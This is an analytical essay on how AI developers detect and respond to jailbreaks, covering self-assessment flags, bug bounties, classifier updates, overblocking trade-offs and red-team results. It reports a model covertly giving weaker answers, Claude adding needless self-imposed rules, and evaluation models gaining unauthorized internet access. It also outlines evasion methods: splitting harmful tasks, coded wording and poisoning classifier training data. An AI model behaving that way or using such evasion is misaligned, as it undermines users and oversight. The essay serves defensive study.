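In October 2026, Anthropic described a cheaper way to check finished answers, called self-assessment. After responding, Claude follows a hidden instruction to judge whether the conversation involved potential harm. Its note can include the reason for a flag, the category of harm, its priority and whether Claude refused, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Users don't see the note, and self-assessment doesn't block anything. It has run since June and covers a large share of Claude's traffic.

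On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones, and the reported false-positive rate was 1%. Because the detection rates only cover conversations the expensive classifier flagged, an attack that both systems miss doesn't lower them. New attacks are probably the most likely to be missed by both.

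Claude's review of a conversation adds only about ten tokens and less than 2% to computing costs because Claude has already processed the conversation, according to Prothom Alo's Bengali report *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*. In another test, researchers left certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of those threats. This is encouraging for detecting harms on new subjects, but it is weaker evidence about new ways of disguising an attack, because the attacker is then trying to mislead the same model that does the review.

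In Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests, attackers succeeded 54% of the time when self-assessment was the only safeguard, according to ABP Live, a Hindi-language news site. That rate was lower than with no safeguard but higher than with real-time blocking. The guarded model does the self-assessment itself, so improving it presumably means changing the hidden instruction or retraining the model.

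### How a slow check can train a fast one

A check that runs after the model answers can't block a harmful answer, but it can provide training data for the classifier meant to block later ones.

The fast classifier has to judge an answer from its opening words, and each false alarm interrupts someone. A slower check can use much more computation to analyze the whole conversation, including whether an attack worked. Its false alarms take up reviewers' time but don't interrupt users, so the developer can let it flag more conversations. When it flags an exchange that the fast classifier allowed, the fast classifier has probably made a mistake. Once a person has confirmed the attack, the developer can generate variants of it and train on them.

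Checks for missed attacks can flag too many conversations for people to read. Suppose the fast classifier missed 100 successful attacks among a million harmless conversations. A check that catches 78% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless conversations would catch 78 of those attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real. A developer would need to sort the flags by priority, group similar ones or run a classifier that uses more compute on them before asking people to read any.

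A flag that comes too late to protect the victim can still be useful for an update. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether monitors flag an AI agent's misuse between its first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. In one of their transcripts, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 would be correct but too late to prevent the theft, though it could still give the developer an example to train on.

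In the study, monitors could usually distinguish harmful transcripts from harmless ones, but when a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, they were poor at flagging the right moment. This timing problem matters less for training data than for blocking, though someone may have to work out which part of the conversation was harmful.

### Reports from outside

Sometimes an outsider finds the attack first and tells the developer. Anthropic has offered outsiders payment for finding flaws through two private bug bounties on HackerOne, one for model safety and one for security vulnerabilities. It also has an email address for reporting jailbreaks. When it brought Fable 5 back, it announced another HackerOne program, this one for cyber jailbreaks, and a team to watch its main submission channels around the clock.

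A good report includes prompts that work, so it can remove most of the detection stage. A report from a researcher may even arrive before any attacker has used the method. Amazon's report on Fable 5, for instance, reached Anthropic within about two days of the model's release. Monitoring the submission channels continuously shortens the wait for review, which accounts for 12 of the 124 hours in the invented example.

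The developer then has to decide which reports are urgent. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed four criteria for its shared severity framework:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can already do the same thing | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many offensive tasks |
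| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker obtains, so they roughly correspond to h in the earlier formula. Ease of weaponization and discoverability affect r(t), how quickly use can grow. If somebody posts a jailbreak, its discoverability score could go from low to high within hours, so a developer shouldn't treat that score as fixed.

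Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids. These would give users some protection while the full fix is still in training.

The criteria might also have made the dispute over Fable 5 easier to settle. Anthropic in effect argued for a low score on capability gain, while the officials' claims implied high scores on both capability gain and breadth. With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have identified which claims to test.

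Anthropic called the framework a work in progress and expected it to change as partners gave feedback.

### Detection without stored conversations

Many business customers want zero data retention, which means the developer discards prompts and answers after analyzing them. A real-time classifier still works, but the developer can't compare requests across days and accounts or search old conversations for a newly discovered attack.

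Some misuse is visible only in such comparisons. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* describes a group of accounts whose individual requests didn't necessarily break Anthropic's rules. Asking for blog keywords is harmless, but investigators found the accounts belonged to a network of spammers.

Old records can also reveal problems that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. These weren't jailbreaks, but they show that detection can take months and may depend on whether the records were kept.

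Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, and that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that this supports keeping data for some time, but not for 30 days in particular.

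Many regulated companies couldn't accept the rule. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) as an alternative and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. Its public beta opened on November 23, so for almost 12 weeks Anthropic accepted weaker detection for those customers.

EFS keeps the 30-day requirement, but customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, makes occasional 15-minute scans for signs of sophisticated attacks (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). When it finds something, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't read the conversations. The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's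 Claude Misuse Beta*).

EFS restores the ability to detect patterns across requests, but it doesn't directly supply examples for updating a classifier. Anthropic can't use the stored data to train models or classifiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). If a new jailbreak appeared only in one bank's traffic, the scan might flag it quickly, but the bank's staff would have to review it. Anthropic would then need to recreate the attack from their report or get an example it had permission to use. The response could therefore still be slow, even with good automated detection.

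On Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests through the main developer interface but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

The problem may be harder for OpenAI. It offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models and is testing a system that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them. An automated classifier could presumably still run inside such a system, but OpenAI's staff could not read the conversations to learn about a new attack.

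### False examples in the update loop

If a classifier learns automatically from what users type, attackers can try to influence what it learns. They might make harmless requests look like attacks so that the next version blocks ordinary users, or get harmful requests labeled as harmless in the training data so that the next version allows them. Huang and colleagues' poisoning attacks did both kinds of damage.

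Self-labeling can put wrong labels in the training data even without deliberate sabotage. Piet and colleagues' retrained classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the successful machine-generated attacks it had never seen. If such attacks had appeared in its weekly data, it would probably have labeled most of them harmless and passed those labels to the next version. Piet and colleagues say poisoning didn't occur in their experiment because the attacks changed slowly, but an attacker has no reason to change them that slowly.

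Usually, a person confirms the attack before training begins, as at Sangfor. A reviewer can also find out whether a sudden increase in similar prompts came from many users or from one person with many accounts.

Even after confirmation, nobody reads all the thousands of variants that a language model generates, so the developer should also test each new version of the classifier on harmful and harmless examples that outsiders can't influence. If a new version starts blocking a harmless topic, the developer can find the problem before release.

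Human confirmation needn't slow the response much. Sangfor's staff take about two hours to confirm each threat, which is less than 2% of the 124 hours in the invented example. The 12-hour wait for a reviewer adds more delay, and a developer can shorten it by keeping someone on call.

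## What does a quick update cost ordinary users?

A developer that has confirmed an attack may be able to build a fix within a day, but a hurried fix tends to block too many harmless requests. The classifier Anthropic trained after the June 2026 bypass of Claude Fable 5 stopped the reported technique but also interrupted more people who were only debugging code.

### Why hurried fixes block too much

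At first, the developer has few examples of the attack. It has even fewer examples of harmless requests that resemble the attack, because nobody had a reason to collect them before the attack appeared. Generating variants of the attack adds more attack examples, but on its own it worsens this imbalance, and the classifier may learn to flag the attack's disguise even in harmless requests.

The shortage of harmless look-alikes also makes overblocking hard to measure. If a classifier wrongly blocks none of *n* harmless examples, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/*n*, by a standard rule of thumb. With 60 look-alikes and no mistakes, the true rate on such requests could still be 5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 look-alikes with no mistakes.

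The developer has to choose a threshold anyway, and while people are using a dangerous attack, it makes sense to err on the side of blocking.

Later work can recover a lot of precision. Sharma and colleagues put robustness first in their early prototype, which refused about 44% of traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They then wrote many more harmless rules, reset the thresholds and rewrote the training examples in more ways. Classifiers built this way to cover the same broad range of weapons refused about 1.74%. The prototype wasn't an emergency update, though, and the researchers don't say how much each change contributed.

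### The safety margin

Some overblocking is deliberate, because developers add a safety margin of probably harmless requests. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic described how its classifiers were meant to treat four groups of cybersecurity requests:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
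| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, responding to a break-in | Allow, though the margin catches some |

According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A programmer who never asks about biology benefited from the earlier release, but for a nurse, the blocked questions outweighed that benefit.

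### The price of catching a few more attacks

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are attacks. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Normal setting | Emergency setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks caught | 95% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Attacks blocked per day | 95 | 99 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked per day | About 5,000 | About 20,000 |
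| Share of blocks that stop an attack | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The emergency setting blocks 4 more attacks but also about 15,000 more harmless exchanges, or about 3,750 for each additional attack blocked. That may be worth it if the attack could help someone make a nerve agent, but almost certainly isn't if the attack produces only what any small model would write on request.

As an attack spreads, the emergency setting blocks fewer harmless exchanges for each additional attack it catches. With 10,000 attacks a day, it would catch 400 more and block fewer than 40 harmless exchanges for each. A developer therefore has good reason to use a strict setting during an outbreak and relax it afterward. Anthropic released revised cyber safeguards 62 days after Fable 5's return. Over 62 days at the original attack rate, the emergency setting would block about 930,000 additional harmless exchanges to stop 248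 attacks.

Training the classifier on the new technique can block fewer harmless exchanges than lowering its threshold, because a lower threshold affects every subject the classifier covers. Suppose 10,000 harmless exchanges a day resemble the attack. A hastily trained classifier that blocked half of them would add 5,000 mistakes a day, compared with 15,000 from lowering the threshold. One trained on enough harmless look-alikes might add only a few hundred.

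### Refusal rates on live traffic

Anthropic has published two refusal rates for its weapons classifiers that people may be tempted to compare directly:

| | 2025 system | January 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% flagged |
| What was counted | Conversations | Individual queries |
| Sample | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | A month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
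| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues call 0.05% substantially lower than 0.38%, which would be a reduction of 87%. But the 0.38% was counted by conversation, which tends to give a higher rate than counting by query because a conversation can contain many queries, each of which could be refused. The older sample was also small. An increase of 0.38 points is 19 conversations out of 5,000, and chance could plausibly have put the measured increase anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

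The choice of subject matters as well. Sharma and colleagues' 1.74% and 0.38% came from the same method with different constitutions.

For a fairer comparison, Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design and put its refusal rate on production traffic at 0.073%, so the new system reduced refusals by about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused even less often, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they cost more to run and testers found serious vulnerabilities in them more often.

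The 0.05% includes any real attacks that the classifier flagged, so it isn't exactly a false-positive rate. It is also an average, and the rate varies widely between users. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their fine-tuned classifiers did.

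Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to a per-exchange rate of 0.05%, because a session can include many exchanges. If each exchange independently had a 0.1% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of 50-exchange sessions would contain at least one flag.

### The slower, more precise update

Refining Fable 5's biology classifier took much longer than a quick patch would. Anthropic announced the revision on August 7, 2026, 59 days after the model's release. Its staff had spent "several weeks" rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and had asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. The staff then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

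In Anthropic's own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users should notice the improvement most in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. If almost every biology question fell back at launch, very roughly one in seven still does. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design are among those that still fall back, so Anthropic says Fable 5 still isn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

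The cyber revision came on September 1 with Claude Fable 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports a 60% reduction in false positives. However, Logan Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as promising users of its coding tool, Claude Code, "around 60% fewer interventions per session". The claims aren't equivalent, because an intervention can be correct.

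Part of the reduction came from a looser policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the new safeguards allow anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. They still block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to need it. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times. If the new policy permits 30 of those requests and the better classifier avoids another 30 mistakes, interventions fall by 60%, but only half of that drop comes from greater accuracy.

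It is also unclear how much of the improvement reversed the damage from the quick fix in July. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, before that fix, while the sentence Kelly quotes compares it with Fable 5's "previous safeguards". Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks.

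These dates fit the idea that a precise classifier takes longer to make than a first fix. Anthropic trained its quick cyber classifier and got it approved within 18 days, then took another two months to release a more precise one. But the timing of the second release may have depended on when Fable 5.1 was ready, and the biology revision replaced a deliberately broad launch classifier rather than an emergency patch. Anthropic hasn't published how long it worked on any of these classifiers.

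Sangfor's 16-hour updates included harmless look-alikes from the start, so a quick update doesn't have to be crude. The subject may explain the difference, since separating a betting guide from a warning about betting is fairly easy, while deciding which pathogen questions are safe takes specialists.

### Did more attacks get through?

A developer can reduce false positives by making the classifier flag less, so the 85% and 60% figures mean little without the rate of missed attacks. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a check of either figure.

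The evidence on cyberattacks is mostly reassuring. Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on Anthropic's set of harmful requests, although a perfect score can't reveal a small decline. Anthropic also used a language model as an automated attacker, which could call the guarded model up to 400 times per attempt. The attacker was notified when the safeguards blocked it and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against these attacks.

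Anthropic also hired outside testers:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it did get one by splitting the task into permitted pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps.
- 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 questions, both dual-use.

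This makes a large increase in missed attacks unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one.

The looser policy also changes which outputs count as classifier misses. Gray Swan's attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities in code and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic's policy now permits this. In June, fairly similar output from Fable 5 had been enough to trigger export controls.

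Much less public evidence is available for biology. Anthropic says the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on dangerous content but gives no detection rate for either version.

### Complaints from users

Even people who liked Fable 5 noticed the overblocking. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the release "super exciting" but its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The interventions may also have lost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said the interventions were partly why his users wanted to rely less on Claude (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

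The angriest complaints were about a safeguard that Anthropic expected to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. When Fable 5 detected work on developing advanced AI models, it was designed to give weaker answers without telling the user. Researchers found this in the system card and accused the company of secret sabotage. On June 10, a day after the release, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that there would be more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

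Users remained suspicious long after the hidden safeguard was gone. In late November, Anthropic's Edwin Arbus was still denying that the company had trained Claude to sabotage users' work, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). He blamed some of the complaints on overcaution. During a long task, Claude can set itself extra rules and keep following them after they stop being useful. Updating a classifier can't fix that, because the fault is in the model it guards. Anthropic is working on a fix for future models, and for now it suggests that users ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

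In contrast, classifiers probably caused much of the blocking in biology and cybersecurity. When Anthropic tested the models without classifiers, Fable 5 refused only 0.59% of sensitive but harmless prompts under Claude.ai's standard instructions, and Fable 5.1 refused 0.34%.

### Making fewer mistakes

The most direct remedy is to train on pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, but this works only if their wording differs in a way the classifier can learn. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send the same request, and more training data would not help the classifier tell them apart.

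A shadow deployment can also reveal mistakes before the new classifier blocks anyone. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs for a month, which is too long in an emergency, but on a busy service an hour can be enough for a good estimate of the flag rate. In the invented example, an hour's traffic is about 417,000 exchanges, and a classifier that flagged 0.2% of them would log about 830. Staff would have to read a sample of these to learn how many were mistakes, though customers' privacy terms may prevent this. An hour could also miss a group that uses the service at other times of day. The new classifier blocks no attacks during the test, so the developer still needs a temporary measure, such as a stricter threshold on the old one.

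An update that makes a classifier more precise can also make it miss attacks it used to catch, so developers should test it on earlier attacks, as Sangfor does. It makes sense to test it on past false positives too. Both test sets contain only known cases, and both need revising when the policy changes. For example, after Anthropic allowed searches for vulnerabilities in source code, a test that still labeled those requests harmful would have counted it as an error when the classifier correctly allowed them.

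### Making mistakes less costly

Fallback reduces the harm from a mistaken block because the user still gets an answer from a weaker model. For an everyday health question, that answer may be just as good. But a user who chose Fable 5.1 for difficult security work gets little benefit from it if the classifier keeps intervening. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 then performs nearly the same on cyber tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8.

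A visible notice lets the user rephrase the request, switch models or report a mistake. After the dispute over hidden limits, Anthropic announced that flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop that category of refusals. Notices also help attackers, who learn which attempts the classifier caught. I think the benefit to ordinary users usually outweighs that risk, since an attacker can often guess from a weak answer that something intervened.

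Verified access addresses requests that no classifier can judge from their text. A penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit, and the request is legitimate only if the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives vetted defenders reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. A similar program covers life scientists.

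These programs do little for people with an occasional question, or for students and independent researchers who can't pass the checks. They can also exclude whole countries. When Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, launched, verified access was open only to US organizations, according to claudefa.st, an unofficial blog about Claude. A hospital researcher outside the US would have had to wait for the programs to expand or for a more precise classifier.

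## When is updating the classifier not enough?

Updating a classifier changes what it has learned, but not what input it receives or whether the person running the model keeps the classifier on. Developers therefore need to redesign the system to fix some failures, and can only address others outside the classifier.

### A fault that more data couldn't fix

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Testers later found two kinds of attack that exploited this split. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request among harmless material so that the input classifier didn't recognize it. In the other, the guarded model worded its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the request.

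Retraining the output classifier couldn't have solved the second problem. Two people can receive exactly the same answer even though one asked an innocent question and the other had arranged for ordinary words to stand for dangerous ones. The output classifier reads only the answer, so it has to give both cases the same score, and any threshold will get one of them wrong. More training data would only improve the classifier's estimate of how often that text is harmful, which is almost never.

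An exchange classifier also reads the request, so it can score the two cases differently. It also helps with requests split into pieces. Cunningham and colleagues found that the guarded model often reassembles the pieces as it answers, and that the result tends to resemble the coded text their classifiers had already learned to block.

Anthropic published the original design in early 2025 and its replacement in January 2026. Publication dates don't reliably show how long the engineering took, but a redesign clearly takes more work than one of Sangfor's 16-hour updates.

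### The January 2026 system

The final system pairs a probe with an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It takes a moving average of the probe's scores as the answer arrives, so a single odd word is unlikely to stop an answer. If the average crosses a low threshold, the Haiku classifier scores the exchange too, and the combined score is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

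For example, a probe score of 2.0 corresponds to an 88% probability of harm. If the Haiku classifier gives −3.0, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. With a threshold of 50%, the system would let the exchange continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

Averaging works best when the two classifiers make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than a second separate classifier's scores did. Combining the probe with Haiku let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while combining Haiku with the other separate classifier helped only modestly. The researchers chose the weights on the same attacks they used for testing, which inflates the results, though probably not by much, because equal weights worked nearly as well.

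Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final output. This is plausible, but the recorded attacks can't settle it, because the people who wrote them presumably weren't trying to fool a probe.

### How certain is the improvement?

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by having outsiders look for universal jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five.

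| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

I calculated the intervals myself, treating each count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for rare, independent events. A count of one is compatible with an expected count from about 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing that range by 198 thousand queries gives 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand.

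That range includes the oldest system's measured rate. If the final system were as easy to break as the oldest, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The final system may well be the best of the four, but the ranking is less certain than it appears from the measured rates alone.

The evidence for judging requests and answers together is somewhat stronger. All three newer systems do this, and testers found a total of 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to them, less than half the old rate. If the older and newer designs were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favor of the newer ones about 5% of the time.

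These calculations assume that only the classifiers changed, but the guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the oldest system to Claude Opus 4 for the next two and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers mostly determine how robust the whole system is. They also changed the questions and the bounty before testing the two-classifier design, which could have affected how hard people tried and how easily they succeeded. A tester who finds one hole may also find a similar one soon afterward, so the true intervals are probably wider.

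Attacks that obtained all eight answers were rarer. Testers found four against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours by their own count, and one against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the other two designs, but experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but it could also fail against people with better tools.

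### Attackers who adapt to each update

A determined attacker can study the updated classifier and look for another way past it. The altered attacks in the "Rapid Response" experiment were a mild version of this, because the researchers chose them in advance. An attacker can also look for areas where the developer can't easily make good training data, such as the low-resource language for which Sangfor's automated updates failed.

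Putting the defense in the guarded model doesn't remove this problem. Representation rerouting is a strong method of changing the model to stop it from producing harmful answers, but Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke it within hours of its release.

In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two attacks that used elaborate disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) advises developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable, and reports that automated search can still defeat deployed classifiers.

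A classifier that can be beaten may still be worth updating, because it can make attacks too expensive for many people. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measured this cost in July 2026. It built attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, then tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts on each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The costs come from *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026):

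| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The difference is large enough to matter to an amateur, but $14,200 is very little for a government or a successful criminal group. The true cost for the last two models is unknown because FAR.AI never found a universal jailbreak for them. FAR.AI describes its attacks as basic, so a more sophisticated search might be cheaper. The test also covered each model's safeguards as a whole, so we can't tell from it how much of the protection came from classifiers.

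Attackers can also use whichever model is easiest to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's own account of the test, concludes that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can access. If an attacker can get what they want from Grok, a better classifier on Claude won't prevent much harm. A better classifier matters more when only the better-guarded models can give the help the attacker wants.

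### The value of repeated work

Updates can also force an attacker to keep finding new jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker needs 200 hours of access to a model and spends 30 hours finding each jailbreak. With these invented figures, the total work depends heavily on the developer's response time:

| Response time | Jailbreaks needed | Hours spent finding them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never responds | 1 | 30 |
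| 120 hours | 2 | 60 |
| 24 hours | 9 | 270 |

With a 24-hour response, the attacker spends more time finding jailbreaks than using the model. This assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak and that each fix also stops altered versions of the attack, so the attacker has to start over. If the attacker could revive a blocked jailbreak with an hour of small changes, nine jailbreaks would take only 38 hours.

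Account bans can increase the time an attacker needs to find a jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) suggests a way for developers to measure this increase. Testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and for each ban the developer adds the time needed to get a new account to their total. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks. If a 30-hour search led to ten bans and each new account took six hours to get, the jailbreak would take 90 hours instead of 30.

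Bans are particularly useful against people who keep trying. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's tracker of AI hazards found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A classifier that blocks 95% of attempts protects much better if the developer closes the account after the tenth attempt than if the attacker can make a thousand.

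### When one answer is enough

Making an attacker start over helps only if the attacker still needs the model. Peng and colleagues point out that responding after an attack works best when causing harm takes sustained use of the model. An update that arrives partway through a long technical process might leave the attacker with an incomplete plan. If one answer is enough to cause harm, even a fast update comes too late to protect the first victim.

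In cybersecurity, a long intrusion may require help at many stages, but a single answer could reveal a serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating because of one especially dangerous output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

What people first use a new jailbreak for also matters. If hobbyists use it to make a model swear, the developer may notice and block it before anyone uses it for something dangerous. The developer gets no such warning if someone keeps the jailbreak secret and asks the dangerous question first.

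Clymer and colleagues turn this into a requirement for response time. Their hypothetical developer commits to correcting problems within a month, so it must show that expected harm would stay below a set limit for the next month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. The month is arbitrary, and a developer would substitute its own conservative estimate.

In simplified form, the requirement is

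harm per year without safeguards × response time in years < acceptable harm

Here are three invented cases with an acceptable harm of $10 million:

| Expected harm per year without safeguards | Longest acceptable response time |
|---|---|
| $60 million | 2 months |
| $600 million | 6 days |
| $60 billion | 88 minutes |

In the $60 million case, a developer could take weeks over an update and even retrain the model. With $600 million at stake, it would need fast detection and review as well as a fast classifier update. At $60 billion, Sangfor's 16 hours would be far too long. The formula assumes that harm builds up evenly, so it overestimates the time available when most of the damage happens at once.

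### Cutting off access

When a developer can't fix the classifier in time, it can restrict the model first and repair the classifier afterward, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Clymer and colleagues reserve this response for extreme cases.

Withdrawing a model protects against jailbreaks that the developer doesn't understand, but it also takes the model away from everyone who uses it properly. A partial withdrawal takes less away from them. Anthropic did something close to this when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. Developers can also restore access in stages. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that on the day Fable 5 returned, Mythos 5 was still limited to government-approved US organizations.

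A developer has more reason to withdraw a model if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix. Anthropic's draft scale allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and have no near-term mitigation.

The industry's later proposal may give less weight to how long a fix would take. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, opened a draft system for rating jailbreaks for comment until December 21, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four criteria, which are much like Anthropic's and don't measure how long a fix would take. Two jailbreaks could therefore get the same rating even if the developer could block one by tomorrow and had no idea how to block the other. I think a response plan needs an estimate of the time to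 a fix as well as the rating.

### Harm spread over many requests

A classifier can judge every exchange correctly and still not prevent harm, because an attacker can divide a project into small requests that an ordinary user might make. Trajectory Labs did this when it tested Fable 5.1.

A classifier that checks the earlier messages in a conversation may detect the pattern, though this can be difficult if the change is gradual. Kumari reports in *Explained* that, according to Microsoft, one technique of this kind could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. If the attacker uses separate conversations, the classifier may never process the pieces together.

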